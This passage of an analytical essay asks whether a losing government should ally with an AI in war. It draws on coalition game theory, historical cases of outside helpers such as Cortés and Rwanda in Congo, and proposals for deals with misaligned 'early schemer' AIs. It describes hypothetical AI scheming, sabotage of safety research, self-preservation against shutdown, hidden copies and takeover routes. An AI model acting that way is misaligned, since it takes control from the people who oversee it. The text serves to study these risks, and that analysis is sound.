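*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) changes the model in a way that helps with this case. A single player can start a fight, and the stronger side is likely, but not certain, to win. An attacker with power *a* beats a defender with power *d* with probability *a*^α/(*a*^α + *d*^α), where a higher α makes strength matter more.

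With α at 3 and the same powers of 3, 4 and 5, the government and the AI together would beat the rival 73 percent of the time. The government would then beat the AI 30 percent of the time, so it would end up in charge 22 percent of the time. That is slightly less than the 25 percent share of power it would keep if nobody attacked, so it should still refuse to join an attack on the rival.

If the rival attacks first, the government can no longer choose peace. Fighting alone, it would beat the rival 18 percent of the time but would then have to face the AI, so its chance of ending up in charge is only 5 percent. The AI's help raises that chance to 22 percent. A government under attack should therefore accept the help even if it is sure the AI will turn on it. The AI also gains by joining, since its own chance rises from 40 to 52 percent.

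These figures are pessimistic about the aftermath because war costs nothing in the basic version of the model, so the last two players always fight. Polborn and Polborn acknowledge that these players could stay at peace if war were costly. The model also treats a 50% chance of ruling everything as equal in value to a secure half share, whereas most governments would much rather have the secure half.

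In this model, some alliances form even though nobody is under attack and the partners know they will fight each other later. If the three powers had strengths of 9, 10 and 11, the weakest would get 35 percent by joining the middle one against the strongest, instead of the 30 percent it would get from peace. Polborn and Polborn illustrate this with the Soviet leadership after Lenin died in 1924. Stalin first allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on his last three allies. Few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful man in the politburo, so his early partners may have reasoned correctly but underestimated his strength, a mistake officials could easily make about an AI.

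If the government, the AI and the rival have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the AI is the middle power. Polborn and Polborn found that a middle power can sometimes draw the weakest into a war it doesn't want. The middle power attacks the strongest by itself, and the weakest joins in because it would otherwise probably have to face the strongest alone later. An AI that guarded the government's networks could similarly use them to attack the rival's. The rival would blame the government, which would then need the AI's protection.

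### Where the models fit an AI badly

Both models assume that everyone knows everyone else's strength, and that winning a fight doesn't change the winner's strength. Neither assumption fits the AI, which could enter the war with a strength of 2.5, safely below the government's 3, and leave with 4.

The losers also disappear completely in these models. But a government that had switched off every machine it knew about couldn't be certain it had removed the AI, which might have a copy in another country. The AI, by contrast, can easily find out where the government is.

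Survival may also mean something different to an AI. A general who loses a power struggle in a dictatorship expects prison or death and fights to avoid it. An aligned AI might not mind being switched off after the war. A misaligned one might not mind either, if it had arranged for a successor to pursue the same goal. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months loses very little by joining an alliance that will probably destroy it, so a weaker partner's usual reason to refuse doesn't apply.

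### How often victorious allies fight each other

Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, report that twelve of the twenty-six coalitions that have won wars since 1815 later saw at least two of their members go to war with each other. Wolford had already examined the same question in "The Problem of Shared Victory" (2017). This 46 percent rate applies to whole coalitions, not to any given pair of allies. A coalition of ten countries contains 45 pairs, any of which could go to war, while the government and the AI are only one pair.

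Phillips and Wolford found that former partners were more likely to fight when power was shifting between them, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. In the running example, power would be shifting almost by definition, since the AI would be gaining it quickly, and a complete victory would leave the rival weak enough to meet the second condition.

The members of the Balkan League were at war with each other a month after making peace with their common enemy. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire in October 1912 and took nearly all its European territory. Serbia and Bulgaria had agreed beforehand how to divide most of Macedonia, and had named the Russian tsar to settle the rest. Then the great powers created an independent Albania, which deprived Serbia of the Adriatic coast it had counted on, and Serbia refused to give up the parts of Macedonia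 its army held. Serbia and Greece allied against Bulgaria, which attacked them both at the end of June 1913 and lost. The Ottomans used this second war to retake the city of Adrianople.

The Balkan allies had an arbitrator and a written agreement on dividing the spoils, which is more than a government is likely to have with an AI. The agreement failed because the war turned out differently than the allies had assumed, and nobody was willing to enforce it.

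*The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), by the political scientist William Riker, offers a general reason for such breakups. According to his *size principle*, when winners can gain only what losers lose and everyone understands the situation, players form coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra partner takes a share. After a total victory there is nobody left to take anything from, so the winning coalition is too large. Riker's evidence included the coalitions that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. In January 1815, with Napoleon in exile, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their allies, Russia and Prussia. Napoleon's return in March brought the four victors back together.

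Riker's principle applies only if the partners want the same things. A government wants to govern its people, and an AI might want only computing power, which the two could share. But if the AI feared that people would switch it off, it would want control over them as well.

### Switching sides before the war is over

Partners sometimes fall out before they have won. Christia (2012), in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, studied why armed groups keep changing allies in civil wars with several sides. She did fieldwork in Afghanistan and Bosnia and tested her explanation against 53 such wars. Her explanation combines Riker's principle with the commitment problem. Each group wants a coalition large enough to win and small enough to leave it a good share of power, but it also fears winning as the weaker partner. Because nobody can enforce the division of power afterwards, the weaker partner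 often prefers to change sides and prolong the war.

In May 1997 the Uzbek commander Abdul Malik Pahlawan made a power-sharing agreement with the Taliban, who marched into the northern Afghan city of Mazar-i-Sharif. He changed his mind two days later, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*. Alliances shifted less often in most of the wars in Christia's study, about once every three years on average. But an average of 46 percent of the original warring parties had some kind of internal split.

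Christia concluded that shared religion, language or ideology didn't reliably hold alliances together. Leaders chose their partners for reasons of power and then looked for something they had in common. If she is right, officials who enlisted an AI because they were losing might soon tell the public how well it understands the nation's values, and their saying so would be weak evidence that it does.

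Her reviewers admired the fieldwork but thought she had underestimated loyalty. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), Zachariah Mampilly pointed to Sri Lanka, where many eastern Tamil fighters stayed with the Tamil Tigers after their commander broke away and aligned himself with the government. A leader who betrays an ally can lose soldiers who refuse to follow. An AI that changed sides would have no soldiers to lose, unless some of its copies disagreed with the others.

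Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) isolated some of these causes in a laboratory experiment. Participants formed alliances against a joint enemy, and winning partners could then fight each other over the prize. They were more likely to fight if peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts. Expecting such a fight also made an alliance less able to beat the enemy, which is a reason for caution about relying on Niou and Zeigler's model, in which distrust makes allies arm more and improves their chances. Letting partners make non-binding declarations that they wouldn't attack each other made no difference.

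### Stopping short of total victory

If a common enemy keeps partners at peace, the government might be safer with a weakened rival than with none. Suppose the war ends in an armistice that leaves the rival with power 2, the government with 3 and the AI with 4. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nobody then has more than half of the total power. Any two could combine to eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker one refuses and all three survive. A human ally with power 2 would protect the government equally well after a complete victory over the rival.

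The AI's growth limits this protection. If the war raised the AI's power from 4 to 6, it would have more than half of the 11 remaining units and could remove both other parties. The government would then need a stronger ally or a less useful AI.

An armistice is also risky, because the rival might recover its strength and attack again, or use whatever territory it kept to carry out massacres it had already been planning. Phillips and Wolford's result depends on the defeated side remaining a threat, so the government can't have the benefit without some of the danger. An armistice makes most sense if the rival mainly wants territory and the government has good reason to fear the AI.

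### Why NATO outlived the Soviet Union

The best counterexample is NATO, which the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949 against the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Waltz and other realists expected the alliance to fade away. Instead it doubled from 16 members to 32 by 2024, and no two members have gone to war over what to do with the victory.

NATO had some advantages that the winners of a shooting war lack. It hadn't conquered the Soviet Union, so its members had little to divide. Russia also kept thousands of nuclear weapons, and according to Phillips and Wolford, a strong defeated side helps keep the victors together.

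In "Why Alliances Endure or Collapse" (1997), Walt agreed that alliances tend to weaken when the threat does, but he described several things that can keep them going, including institutions, shared values and a leading power willing to bear most of the costs.

Institutions help an alliance outlast its enemy because its headquarters, staff and equipment can take on new jobs, and the people who work there want it to continue. Officials who had built their careers on working with the AI would also want that partnership to continue, but a lasting partnership isn't necessarily a safe one. NATO's members can leave, and its staff in Brussels has never been able to take over their armies, but a government might not have the same protections against an AI.

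Shared values could hold the partnership together much better than a promise, because an AI that wanted the government to remain in charge wouldn't need to be held to one. But wartime cooperation wouldn't show that the AI has such values, since a misaligned AI could also have wanted the rival to lose. By contrast, democracies in NATO could judge each other's values by decades of elections, free newspapers and peaceful changes of government.

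A leading power may keep an alliance together by rewarding loyal members and disciplining the others. The United States could do this for NATO because it was far stronger than its allies, who accepted its lead partly because it had shown little interest in conquering them. In the running example, the government could lead the partnership this way only if it came out of the war stronger than the AI and still able to withhold electricity and computers from it. If the AI came out stronger, the partnership might still survive under the AI's leadership. The government would then be like a small NATO member, except that it would never have been able to establish the leading power's intentions.

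## The record of sides that won with outside help

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine diplomat and political writer, expected a government to end up as its helper's prisoner if the helper came out of the war stronger. In chapter 13 of *The Prince*, he writes of auxiliaries, the troops that one ruler borrows from another, "Losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive" (translation from the University of South Florida's *Concerning Auxiliaries, Mixed Soldiery, and One's Own*). He thought them more dangerous than mercenaries because they arrive as a united army that already obeys somebody else.

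One of Machiavelli's examples is the Byzantine emperor John Cantacuzene, who brought ten thousand Turks into Greece to fight in a civil war in the 1340s. They didn't want to leave when it ended, and Machiavelli traces the Turkish conquest of Greece to that decision. But his main example, Pope Julius II, avoided such an outcome, which Machiavelli attributes to luck. Julius borrowed Spanish troops for a war against Ferrara. The French beat them at Ravenna in 1512, but Swiss soldiers then drove out the French, leaving the pope under nobody's control.

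Machiavelli went further in his *Discourses on Livy* (book II, chapter 20), where he advised rulers to accept almost any terms from an enemy rather than rely entirely on borrowed troops. He describes how the soldiers Rome had left to protect Capua plotted to take the city for themselves. Capua was saved because the soldiers' superiors in Rome discovered the plot and broke it up. A misaligned AI might not have any superiors who could restrain it.

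### Tlaxcala

Tlaxcala was a small confederation east of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Aztec territory surrounded it, and a blockade had long kept out salt and cotton. When Hernán Cortés arrived in September 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him, failed to destroy him, and then joined him.

The next summer the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, inflicting heavy losses, and offered the Tlaxcalans peace if they would turn on the survivors. A young commander named Xicotencatl wanted to accept, but the other leaders overruled him and took the Spaniards in. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other indigenous soldiers, who far outnumbered the Spaniards, helped Cortés capture the city in August 1521. By then Cortés had hanged Xicotencatl for leaving the army.

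Tlaxcala did better than most of its neighbours. Its nobles ran their own town council, and in 1535 the Spanish crown promised never to hand the province to a private lord. Families who went north as colonists in 1591 got the right to ride horses and carry arms. But a Spanish official supervised the council, the crown took tribute in maize, and friars suppressed the old religion. Spanish rule lasted three hundred years, and when it ended Tlaxcala became part of Mexico.

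Most surviving accounts come from people who had something to gain from them. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers recast the conquest as a just war. The Tlaxcalans, who were petitioning for privileges, left their early battles against Cortés out of a pictorial history made around 1552. Their choice to ally with him still looks defensible, because more Spaniards would probably have come anyway and cities that fought them got worse terms. But the Tlaxcalans also helped destroy the one power in the region that might have kept the Spaniards out.

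### Kabila's Congo

After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled to neighbouring Zaire, where President Mobutu Sese Seko armed Rwandan rebels. Rwanda responded by financing and organising a Congolese rebel army under Laurent Kabila, then a fairly obscure figure. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, thinks the rebellion most likely wouldn't have happened without Rwanda's support. It began in September 1996, and by May 1997 Mobutu was in exile and Kabila was president. Kabila regained his independence from Rwanda within about a year, but doing so nearly destroyed him.

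Rwandan officers stayed on, and one of them ran the Congolese army. Many Congolese regarded their new president, Kabila, as a foreign puppet. In July 1998 he ordered the Rwandans home. He also resumed Mobutu's practice of arming Rwandan rebels. In August Rwanda, Uganda and some units of Kabila's own army took control of large parts of the east, according to American Diplomacy's *War and Peace in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2000). The highest troop numbers the two invaders admitted to were 23,760 for Rwanda and 9,600 for Uganda, according to Tamm's *In the Balance*.

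Kabila survived because Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent soldiers, so he now had three new patrons in place of the old one. A bodyguard shot him dead in 2001 and his son took over. The US Army War College's *Congo 1996–2003* (2023) records that the conflict ended with a coalition government that included former rebels. By then the war had killed an enormous number of people, mostly through hunger and disease.

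### Cambodia

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 to remove the Khmer Rouge, who had killed roughly a fifth of the population in less than four years of rule. Cambodian rebels fought alongside the Vietnamese, who, as Salehyan notes, had largely funded and organised them. The rebels became the new government in January 1979, with Vietnamese advisers in the ministries and well over 100,000 Vietnamese soldiers in the country. Vietnam arrested the first prime minister, Pen Sovan, in 1981, apparently because he was too independent, and held him in Hanoi for ten years.

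Vietnam couldn't afford to keep occupying Cambodia. China was arming the Khmer Rouge guerrillas, most Western countries refused to trade with Vietnam, and Soviet aid was running out. Vietnam withdrew its army in 1989. Hun Sen, who had been prime minister since 1985, stayed in power after his party came second in a UN-run election in 1993. He removed his coalition partner by force in 1997 and handed the office to his son in 2023. By then China, which had tried to overthrow him in the 1980s, was Cambodia's closest partner.

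Hun Sen's faction regained its independence by waiting. Ordinary Cambodians were saved from the Khmer Rouge but got a government they have never been able to vote out. A government considering whether it would recover its independence after enlisting an AI should also consider who would share in that independence.

### Larger studies of imposed governments

Three cases are too few to estimate how often things go wrong. Alexander Downes, an American political scientist, collected data on about 120 occasions between 1816 and 2008 when a foreign power imposed a change of government, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Downes argues in *Catastrophic Success* (2021) that a leader installed by outsiders has to satisfy both his patron and his own people, who usually want different things. He risks a revolt if he obeys the patron, and a break with the patron if he follows public opinion,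 as Kabila did in 1998.

In a 2022 post about the book, Downes reported that an imposed change of government more than doubles the probability of a civil war over the next ten years. Imposed leaders also run a greater risk of violent overthrow. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) compared pairs of states in which one had changed the other's government with pairs in which neither had, and counted the disputes between them, from threats up to war, over the following five or ten years. The data covered 95 successful open interventions and 57 covert attempts, 25 of which succeeded.

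| What the outside power did | Risk of civil war over ten years | Disputes between the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Installed a new leader only | More than tripled | More |
| Installed a new leader and new institutions | Rose by less | No clear change |
| Put a recent leader back in power | No change | Fewer |

The last row is closest to the running example, because the government already rules its country and has its own supporters. Kabila had neither advantage in 1996. On this evidence, established governments that accept help have less to fear than factions that would not exist without it.

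In *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, Hashimoto (2017) considers many of the results on disputes fragile. He points out that countries that overthrow each other's governments are usually enemies already and might have fought anyway. He also calls the estimated increases in conflict small, at half a percentage point to two points a year. But an extra two points a year could add up to about 18 points over a decade, a large increase for a country that has just survived a war.

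A lack of disputes doesn't show that the helped side is free, which is a bigger difficulty for the adviser. Downes and O'Rourke expected few conflicts where an autocratic patron had imposed repressive institutions, as in the Soviet sphere during the Cold War. Those governments kept the peace with Moscow largely by doing what it wanted. Likewise, an AI that ran a country through an obedient cabinet would have no disputes with that country.

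### How often weak allies say no

Barbara Elias, another political scientist, came closer to measuring freedom by checking whether weaker partners did what their patrons asked. Her book *Why Allies Rebel* (2020) covers nine foreign interventions against insurgents. Porter (2019), in *Coercing an Ally*, says that the intervening power lost at least a thousand troops in each. For five of the wars (the American ones in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet one in Afghanistan, and India's in Sri Lanka), Elias used archives to study 460 requests from patrons to local allies.

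A separate article by Elias examined 144 requests that the United States made to its allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Even when the Americans asked an ally to contribute to their joint security, there was a 45 percent chance that the ally would leave the work to them. That is a high rate for governments that depended on American money and soldiers to survive.

They could do this because the Americans needed them too. According to PRIO's summary of the book, when patron and ally wanted different things, the patron had real leverage only if it could do the job alone. A foreign army usually couldn't, because it needed local help to collect taxes or appoint village officials. An AI that could do a ministry's work by itself would have the leverage that the United States lacked in South Vietnam and Afghanistan.

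Allies were also more cooperative when the enemy was an acute threat. The government in the running example is losing its war, so it would probably do most of what the AI suggested while the fighting lasted, even if it had refused similar advice in peacetime.

A side that can refuse its patron's demands may also be unable to survive without its help. South Vietnam fell two years after the last American combat troops left. The Soviet-backed government in Kabul lasted three years after the Soviet withdrawal, and a later American-backed government collapsed in 2021 before the Americans had finished leaving. Elias studied long and costly wars that the local side had not yet won, so her results may not apply to allies who have just won quickly.

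### Rebels as agents of foreign states

Rebel groups often face a similar choice. Salehyan reports that 134 of the 285 groups active between 1946 and 2003 had a clear link to a foreign patron, and another 30 allegedly had one. He describes the patron as a *principal* who delegates a task to an *agent*, the rebels. An agent knows more than its principal about its own actions and has its own interests, so it may slack off, disobey or even use the principal's resources against the principal.

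Rebels who accept a patron get weapons, money and somewhere safe to retreat to, but they lose some control over their aims and strategy. Many accept because they expect the government to crush them otherwise. They can regain some independence by finding a second patron, as the Angolan movement UNITA did with the United States and South Africa. To keep control, patrons can give rebels enough to keep fighting but not enough to win. Salehyan illustrates these ideas with cases but does not test them statistically.

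In these terms, the government starts out as the AI's principal. It gives the AI a task and the means to do it, which puts it in Rwanda's position rather than Kabila's. Jordan was in the same position when it hosted Palestinian fighters in the 1960s. The fighters set up checkpoints and collected taxes, and in 1970 Jordan began driving them out by force. It could do this because it still had the stronger army. If the AI became stronger than the government, their roles would reverse, and the government would have to hope that the AI withdrew.

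### Why patrons go home, and whether an AI would

France sent an army and a fleet to help the American colonists beat Britain at Yorktown in 1781, and its soldiers left at the end of 1782. The United States kept its independence, contrary to what Machiavelli would have predicted. France was an ocean away and deep in debt, and it had wanted to weaken Britain rather than govern the colonies. An adviser has to ask whether an AI would have similar reasons to leave.

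Distance would not protect a government from an AI that had helped it win. Rwanda had to fight across a country the size of western Europe to reach Kabila's capital, but the AI would already be in the government's computers. The AI also has no home country to return to, except perhaps the developer's data centre, and the closest equivalent to withdrawal is switching it off.

The cost of staying helped defeat most occupiers. Rwanda had 23,760 soldiers among about 50 million Congolese, or one for every 2,100 people. A common rule of thumb is that controlling a hostile population takes 20 soldiers per 1,000 people, which would have required a million soldiers. An AI could watch people through their phones and cameras without paying or feeding anyone. But as long as it needed people to keep it running, they could make staying difficult by refusing to work.

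Foreign patrons also tend to know much less about the country than their clients do. Salehyan gives rebels' knowledge of the people and terrain as one of the main reasons patrons work through them. The AI, however, may know more than the cabinet, since it reads reports that no minister has time for. People would know more than the AI mainly about things that nobody writes down, such as which colonel would refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

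The patron's aims matter most in the three cases. Vietnam wanted a safe border, and it could leave once it had a friendly government in Phnom Penh. The Spaniards wanted land and labour, so victory gave them a reason to stay. A misaligned AI that was trying to avoid being switched off would have even less reason to leave than the Spaniards. An aligned AI would hand back its passwords when asked, but the government can't tell from any human precedent which kind of AI it has.

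Weaker partners also did better when they had someone else to turn to. Kabila had Angola, and Hun Sen eventually had China. After the Aztecs fell, no other power in Mexico could help Tlaxcala against Spain. The public can help too, because defying an unpopular patron makes a leader more popular. This wouldn't work if voters had come to trust the AI more than the cabinet.

### Cortés as a precedent for AI takeover

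In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for the research group AI Impacts, argued that an AI could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined, contrary to a common view of AI risk. He wrote that Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean had each started with a minuscule share of the region's resources. Within a few years, Cortés and Pizarro had conquered empires and Afonso had seized key trading ports for Portugal.

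He credits their success to somewhat better technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. They were good at finding allies and at judging when they could safely break a promise. In one of his AI scenarios, which closely resembles the running example, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end of the conflict the advisers have become the real rulers.

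Some readers objected that smallpox was the main reason the Spaniards won. It reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, between the Spaniards' flight and their return, and killed the new emperor. Kokotajlo answered that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque, and that even after losing 90 percent of its people, the empire would still have vastly outnumbered Cortés's force. A critic thought that a society with such losses would hardly function. But most of the deaths in Mexico came in later epidemics, after the city had fallen. Smallpox also weakened the Spaniards' allies, the Tlaxcalans, and killed one of their rulers.

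Other readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the gap in technology, since nobody in Mexico had faced cavalry or steel swords. If they are right, these conquests are weaker evidence about an AI with a small advantage, though still relevant to one with a large advantage. Kokotajlo said when he wrote the essay that he was not a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

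His defence against the charge of cherry-picking is less convincing. He argued that three such successes from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors rarely failed. But Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The three successes also belong to a single wave of Iberian expansion, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

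The objections don't affect the most important point for a government considering an offer of help, which is that it can't be sure how powerful its ally will become. Cortés won largely with soldiers from his local allies. One of those allies, the Tlaxcalans, knew he had fewer men than they did, but not how many ships would follow him. A government can likewise measure the computing power its AI uses today but has to guess how much it will be using at the end of the war.

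### Cases that are missing from the record

Writers return to Tlaxcala, Congo and Cambodia because something dramatic happened there. Historians have much less to write about when a helper wins, collects its payment and leaves, so the famous cases probably make outside help look more dangerous than it usually is.

The statistics may have the opposite bias, because a country that its helper annexes can no longer have interstate disputes with it. Bengal is a good example, though it predates Downes's data. In 1757 the English East India Company helped a general named Mir Jafar become its ruler. Three years later the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who tried to take back control and lost a war over it. By 1765 the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes.

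All these helpers were also human, so they needed food and had motives that their partners could roughly guess. Unlike them, the AI runs on machines that belong to the side it is helping. That gives the government an advantage over Tlaxcala, but only while it is still willing and able to switch the machines off. The Tlaxcalans had a chance to stop Cortés in July 1520, when he returned to them with a few hundred exhausted men, many of them wounded. They let him recover because they still needed him against the Aztecs.

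## Whether an alliance can restrain a dangerous partner

The Tlaxcalans stayed with Cortés because they needed him. Other states have allied with a dangerous power because they hoped a treaty would let them watch and restrain it. An official who distrusts the AI could argue for enlisting it on the same grounds, since a system that works with the government every day has fewer chances to work against it in secret.

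### Alliances meant to hold an ally back

In "Alliances, 1815–1945: Weapons of Power and Tools of Management" (1976), the historian Paul Schroeder argued that states used alliances to manage their partners as well as to combine their armies, and that controlling an ally was sometimes the main purpose. Germany's 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary shows how this could work. When Austria and Russia quarrelled over Bulgaria in the late 1880s, Bismarck told Vienna that the treaty didn't cover a war that Austria started. But in July 1914 Germany had few other friends left, and it promised Austria full support against Serbia.

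In *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), the political scientist Patricia Weitsman used the word *tethering* for allying with a dangerous power in order to watch and restrain it. She expected states to do this when each was a moderate threat to the other. If the threat grew, they would look for allies against the dangerous power, and if it became overwhelming, they would submit. One of her cases is the Three Emperors' League, which joined Germany with two rivals in the Balkans, Austria-Hungary and Russia. Its 1881 treaty required the members to consult each other about the region. The league lapsed in 1887 after a quarrel over Bulgaria, but the two rivals hadn't gone to war with each other.

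In *Warring Friends* (2008), Jeremy Pressman found that the stronger ally can usually restrain its partner if it uses its power to do so, but that it often doesn't. Whether it uses that power depends on how united its leaders are, how much the issue matters to them, what other policies they could try, and whether the partner deceives them. Pressman studied six American attempts to restrain Israel, from the Kennedy years to 1991, and counted three as successes.

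The United States succeeded in restraining Israel in 1991. Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel during the Gulf War, hoping to provoke a response that would break up the American coalition with Arab states. The United States refused to give Israel the codes that American and Israeli aircraft needed to recognise each other as friendly. It also sent missile defences and used its own aircraft to hunt the launchers, so Israel got some protection in return for staying out.

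Five years before the earliest of those episodes, the United States had failed to restrain Britain. President Eisenhower warned against using force to retake the Suez Canal from Egypt, but in October 1956 Britain secretly planned an invasion with France and Israel. Eisenhower learned of the plan only when it was under way. He then blocked the international loan that Britain needed to defend the pound, and British troops had left by Christmas. American pressure worked even after the deception because Britain still needed dollars. An AI that had deceived the government might no longer need anything from it by the time officials found out.

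### What enlisting an AI would add

Tethering an AI has some appeal. People can watch how it handles real work, it could lose its computing power by misbehaving, and it isn't working for the rival. But the government can watch the AI without enlisting it, and can keep it from the rival by guarding the machines it runs on. Enlisting it mostly adds a stake in good behaviour, along with a chance to see what the AI does when more is at risk.

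In return, the government gives up some of the power that restraint requires. The United States was much stronger than Britain and Israel throughout Pressman's cases. The AI, however, gains power by helping, and the government comes to depend on it, as Germany had come to depend on Austria by 1914. Tethering also lets the dangerous partner observe the government more closely, so an AI that reads the cabinet's papers could learn how officials intend to restrain it.

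Unless the government can be sure of staying stronger than the AI, it needs a bargain that the AI has its own reasons to keep. Several recent proposals try to design one, though none is about enlisting an AI in a war.

### Legal rights and small trades

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems certain legal rights to make people safer. It models humanity and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability as two players. Each can attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Peace is worth 3,000 to each player and mutual attack 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so in this prisoner's dilemma both attack and end up worse off than at peace.

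A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because whatever the AI gained from it, humans would lose, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually. Humans might also be unable to offer enough. The AI's share would have to come out of the 5,000 humans get by dominating an AI that doesn't resist. They would need to give the AI more than the 1,000 it gets by fighting and keep more than the 3,000 they get from peace. If conflict destroyed a little more, leaving only 3,999 to divide, no split could do both.

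Their solution is ordinary trade. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a bargain that small. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, each side gains more from 1,667 trades than from a successful attack. The paper cites evidence that trade makes people less willing to fight, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

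The calculation ignores any preference for having things sooner. The paper says that including one would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the preference is weak. If each trade counted for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be better. The paper acknowledges that even when trade is worth more than attack, each side will still attack if it expects the other to. It also acknowledges that the incentive to trade disappears for an AI so powerful that it could win at almost no risk and had no use for human labour.

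A government at war would also have trouble with one of Salib and Goldstein's safeguards, which would let AI systems keep these rights only if they didn't use their resources to become better at harming humans. The government in the running example wants the AI to become better at harming the rival's soldiers, and much of that ability would work equally well against the government's own troops.

### Why a bargain might still fail

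Goldstein, one of the two authors, is less hopeful in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's account of failed bargains to a conflict between humans and AI systems. He thinks Fearon's two obstacles, disagreement about who would win and promises that the other side can't trust, are especially likely with an AI. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may assume that an AI could never resist them, and so see no reason to bargain. A sudden jump in the AI's abilities could also make an agreement out of date. Some concessions would themselves weaken the side that made them. An AI that agreed to an off-switch, for example, would be less able to insist on what it was promised in return.

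Goldstein also considers how enemies limit a war. They often spare the other side's cities so that it will spare theirs, which wouldn't work with an AI that has no cities. He suggests remedies such as capping the growth of AI abilities, designing AI systems to be more like people, and even giving them a territory such as Antarctica. A government losing a war would find it very hard to cap the abilities it was counting on. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but also a base out of the government's reach.

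### Deals with systems too weak to take over

*Making deals with early schemers*, published by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in June 2025, suggests bargaining much earlier. It defines an early schemer as an AI that secretly works against its developer but has little chance, roughly 1 percent at most, of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may have different goals, so a modest payment from humans might be the best it can hope for.

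The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees would further the AI's interests in harmless ways. In exchange, the AI would demonstrate how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and report any security flaws it knew about. The deal doesn't require anyone to decide whether the AI really wants things. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AI systems only have to act as if they can make deals.

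An AI would have good reasons to doubt the offer. Once it had confessed, people would have what they wanted, and by default it wouldn't remember the negotiation. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as very badly placed to judge human promises, because people control so much of what these systems see. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people also routinely lie to AIs in tests. The developer has doubts too, because a misaligned AI could accept the deal and continue any sabotage that nobody could detect.

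Stastny and his colleagues answer that the AI would mostly have to trust the foundation's trustees, not the company. Companies could earn some credibility by paying immediately for help they can verify. The trustees would hold most of the money until people had tools good enough to determine from the AI's old records whether it had cheated. The AI would then want humans to stay in charge, because otherwise nobody would pay it. Forethought also supports having companies publish rules about when they will be honest with AI systems, though this helps only if the systems believe the rules are real. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding the problem by choosing deals that people can complete and verify soon.

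In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden (2025) shows how much doubt can reduce the value of an offer. Suppose humanity sincerely promised an AI half of all future resources, but had only a 50 percent chance of keeping its word. If the AI lowered its estimate of that chance to 25 percent because it couldn't trust the evidence it saw, the promise would be worth 12.5 percent of future resources to it. An AI that always wanted more would still prefer a takeover attempt with a 20 percent chance of success.

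Finnveden is more optimistic about AI systems with different goals from each other, because a weak system may have little to gain from another's takeover. He also roughly estimated that if a leading company promised a tenth of its shares for payments to AI systems, the risk of a takeover would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. He thought this was enough to justify more work, but warned against taking the numbers at face value.

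These deals would be more useful to a government before it enlisted the AI than afterwards. Finnveden suggests that a company could offer an AI control over how to spend a billion dollars in exchange for convincing evidence of its own misalignment, as long as the spending didn't make a takeover more likely. A government could make a similar offer while the AI had no prospect of more access. A misaligned AI that expected to control a weapons laboratory would probably refuse the money. If the AI confessed nothing, officials would learn little, because an aligned AI would have nothing to confess.

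### How much the AI has to care about the future

All these bargains require the AI to prefer a long series of modest gains to one large gain from betrayal. Suppose two partners deal with each other every month. Each gets *R* in any month when both cooperate. A partner that betrays the other gets *T* that month, then only *P* in each later month because the cooperation has broken down. If *w* is the weight it gives next month relative to this one, cooperating indefinitely is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) and betrayal is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as betrayal if

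*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

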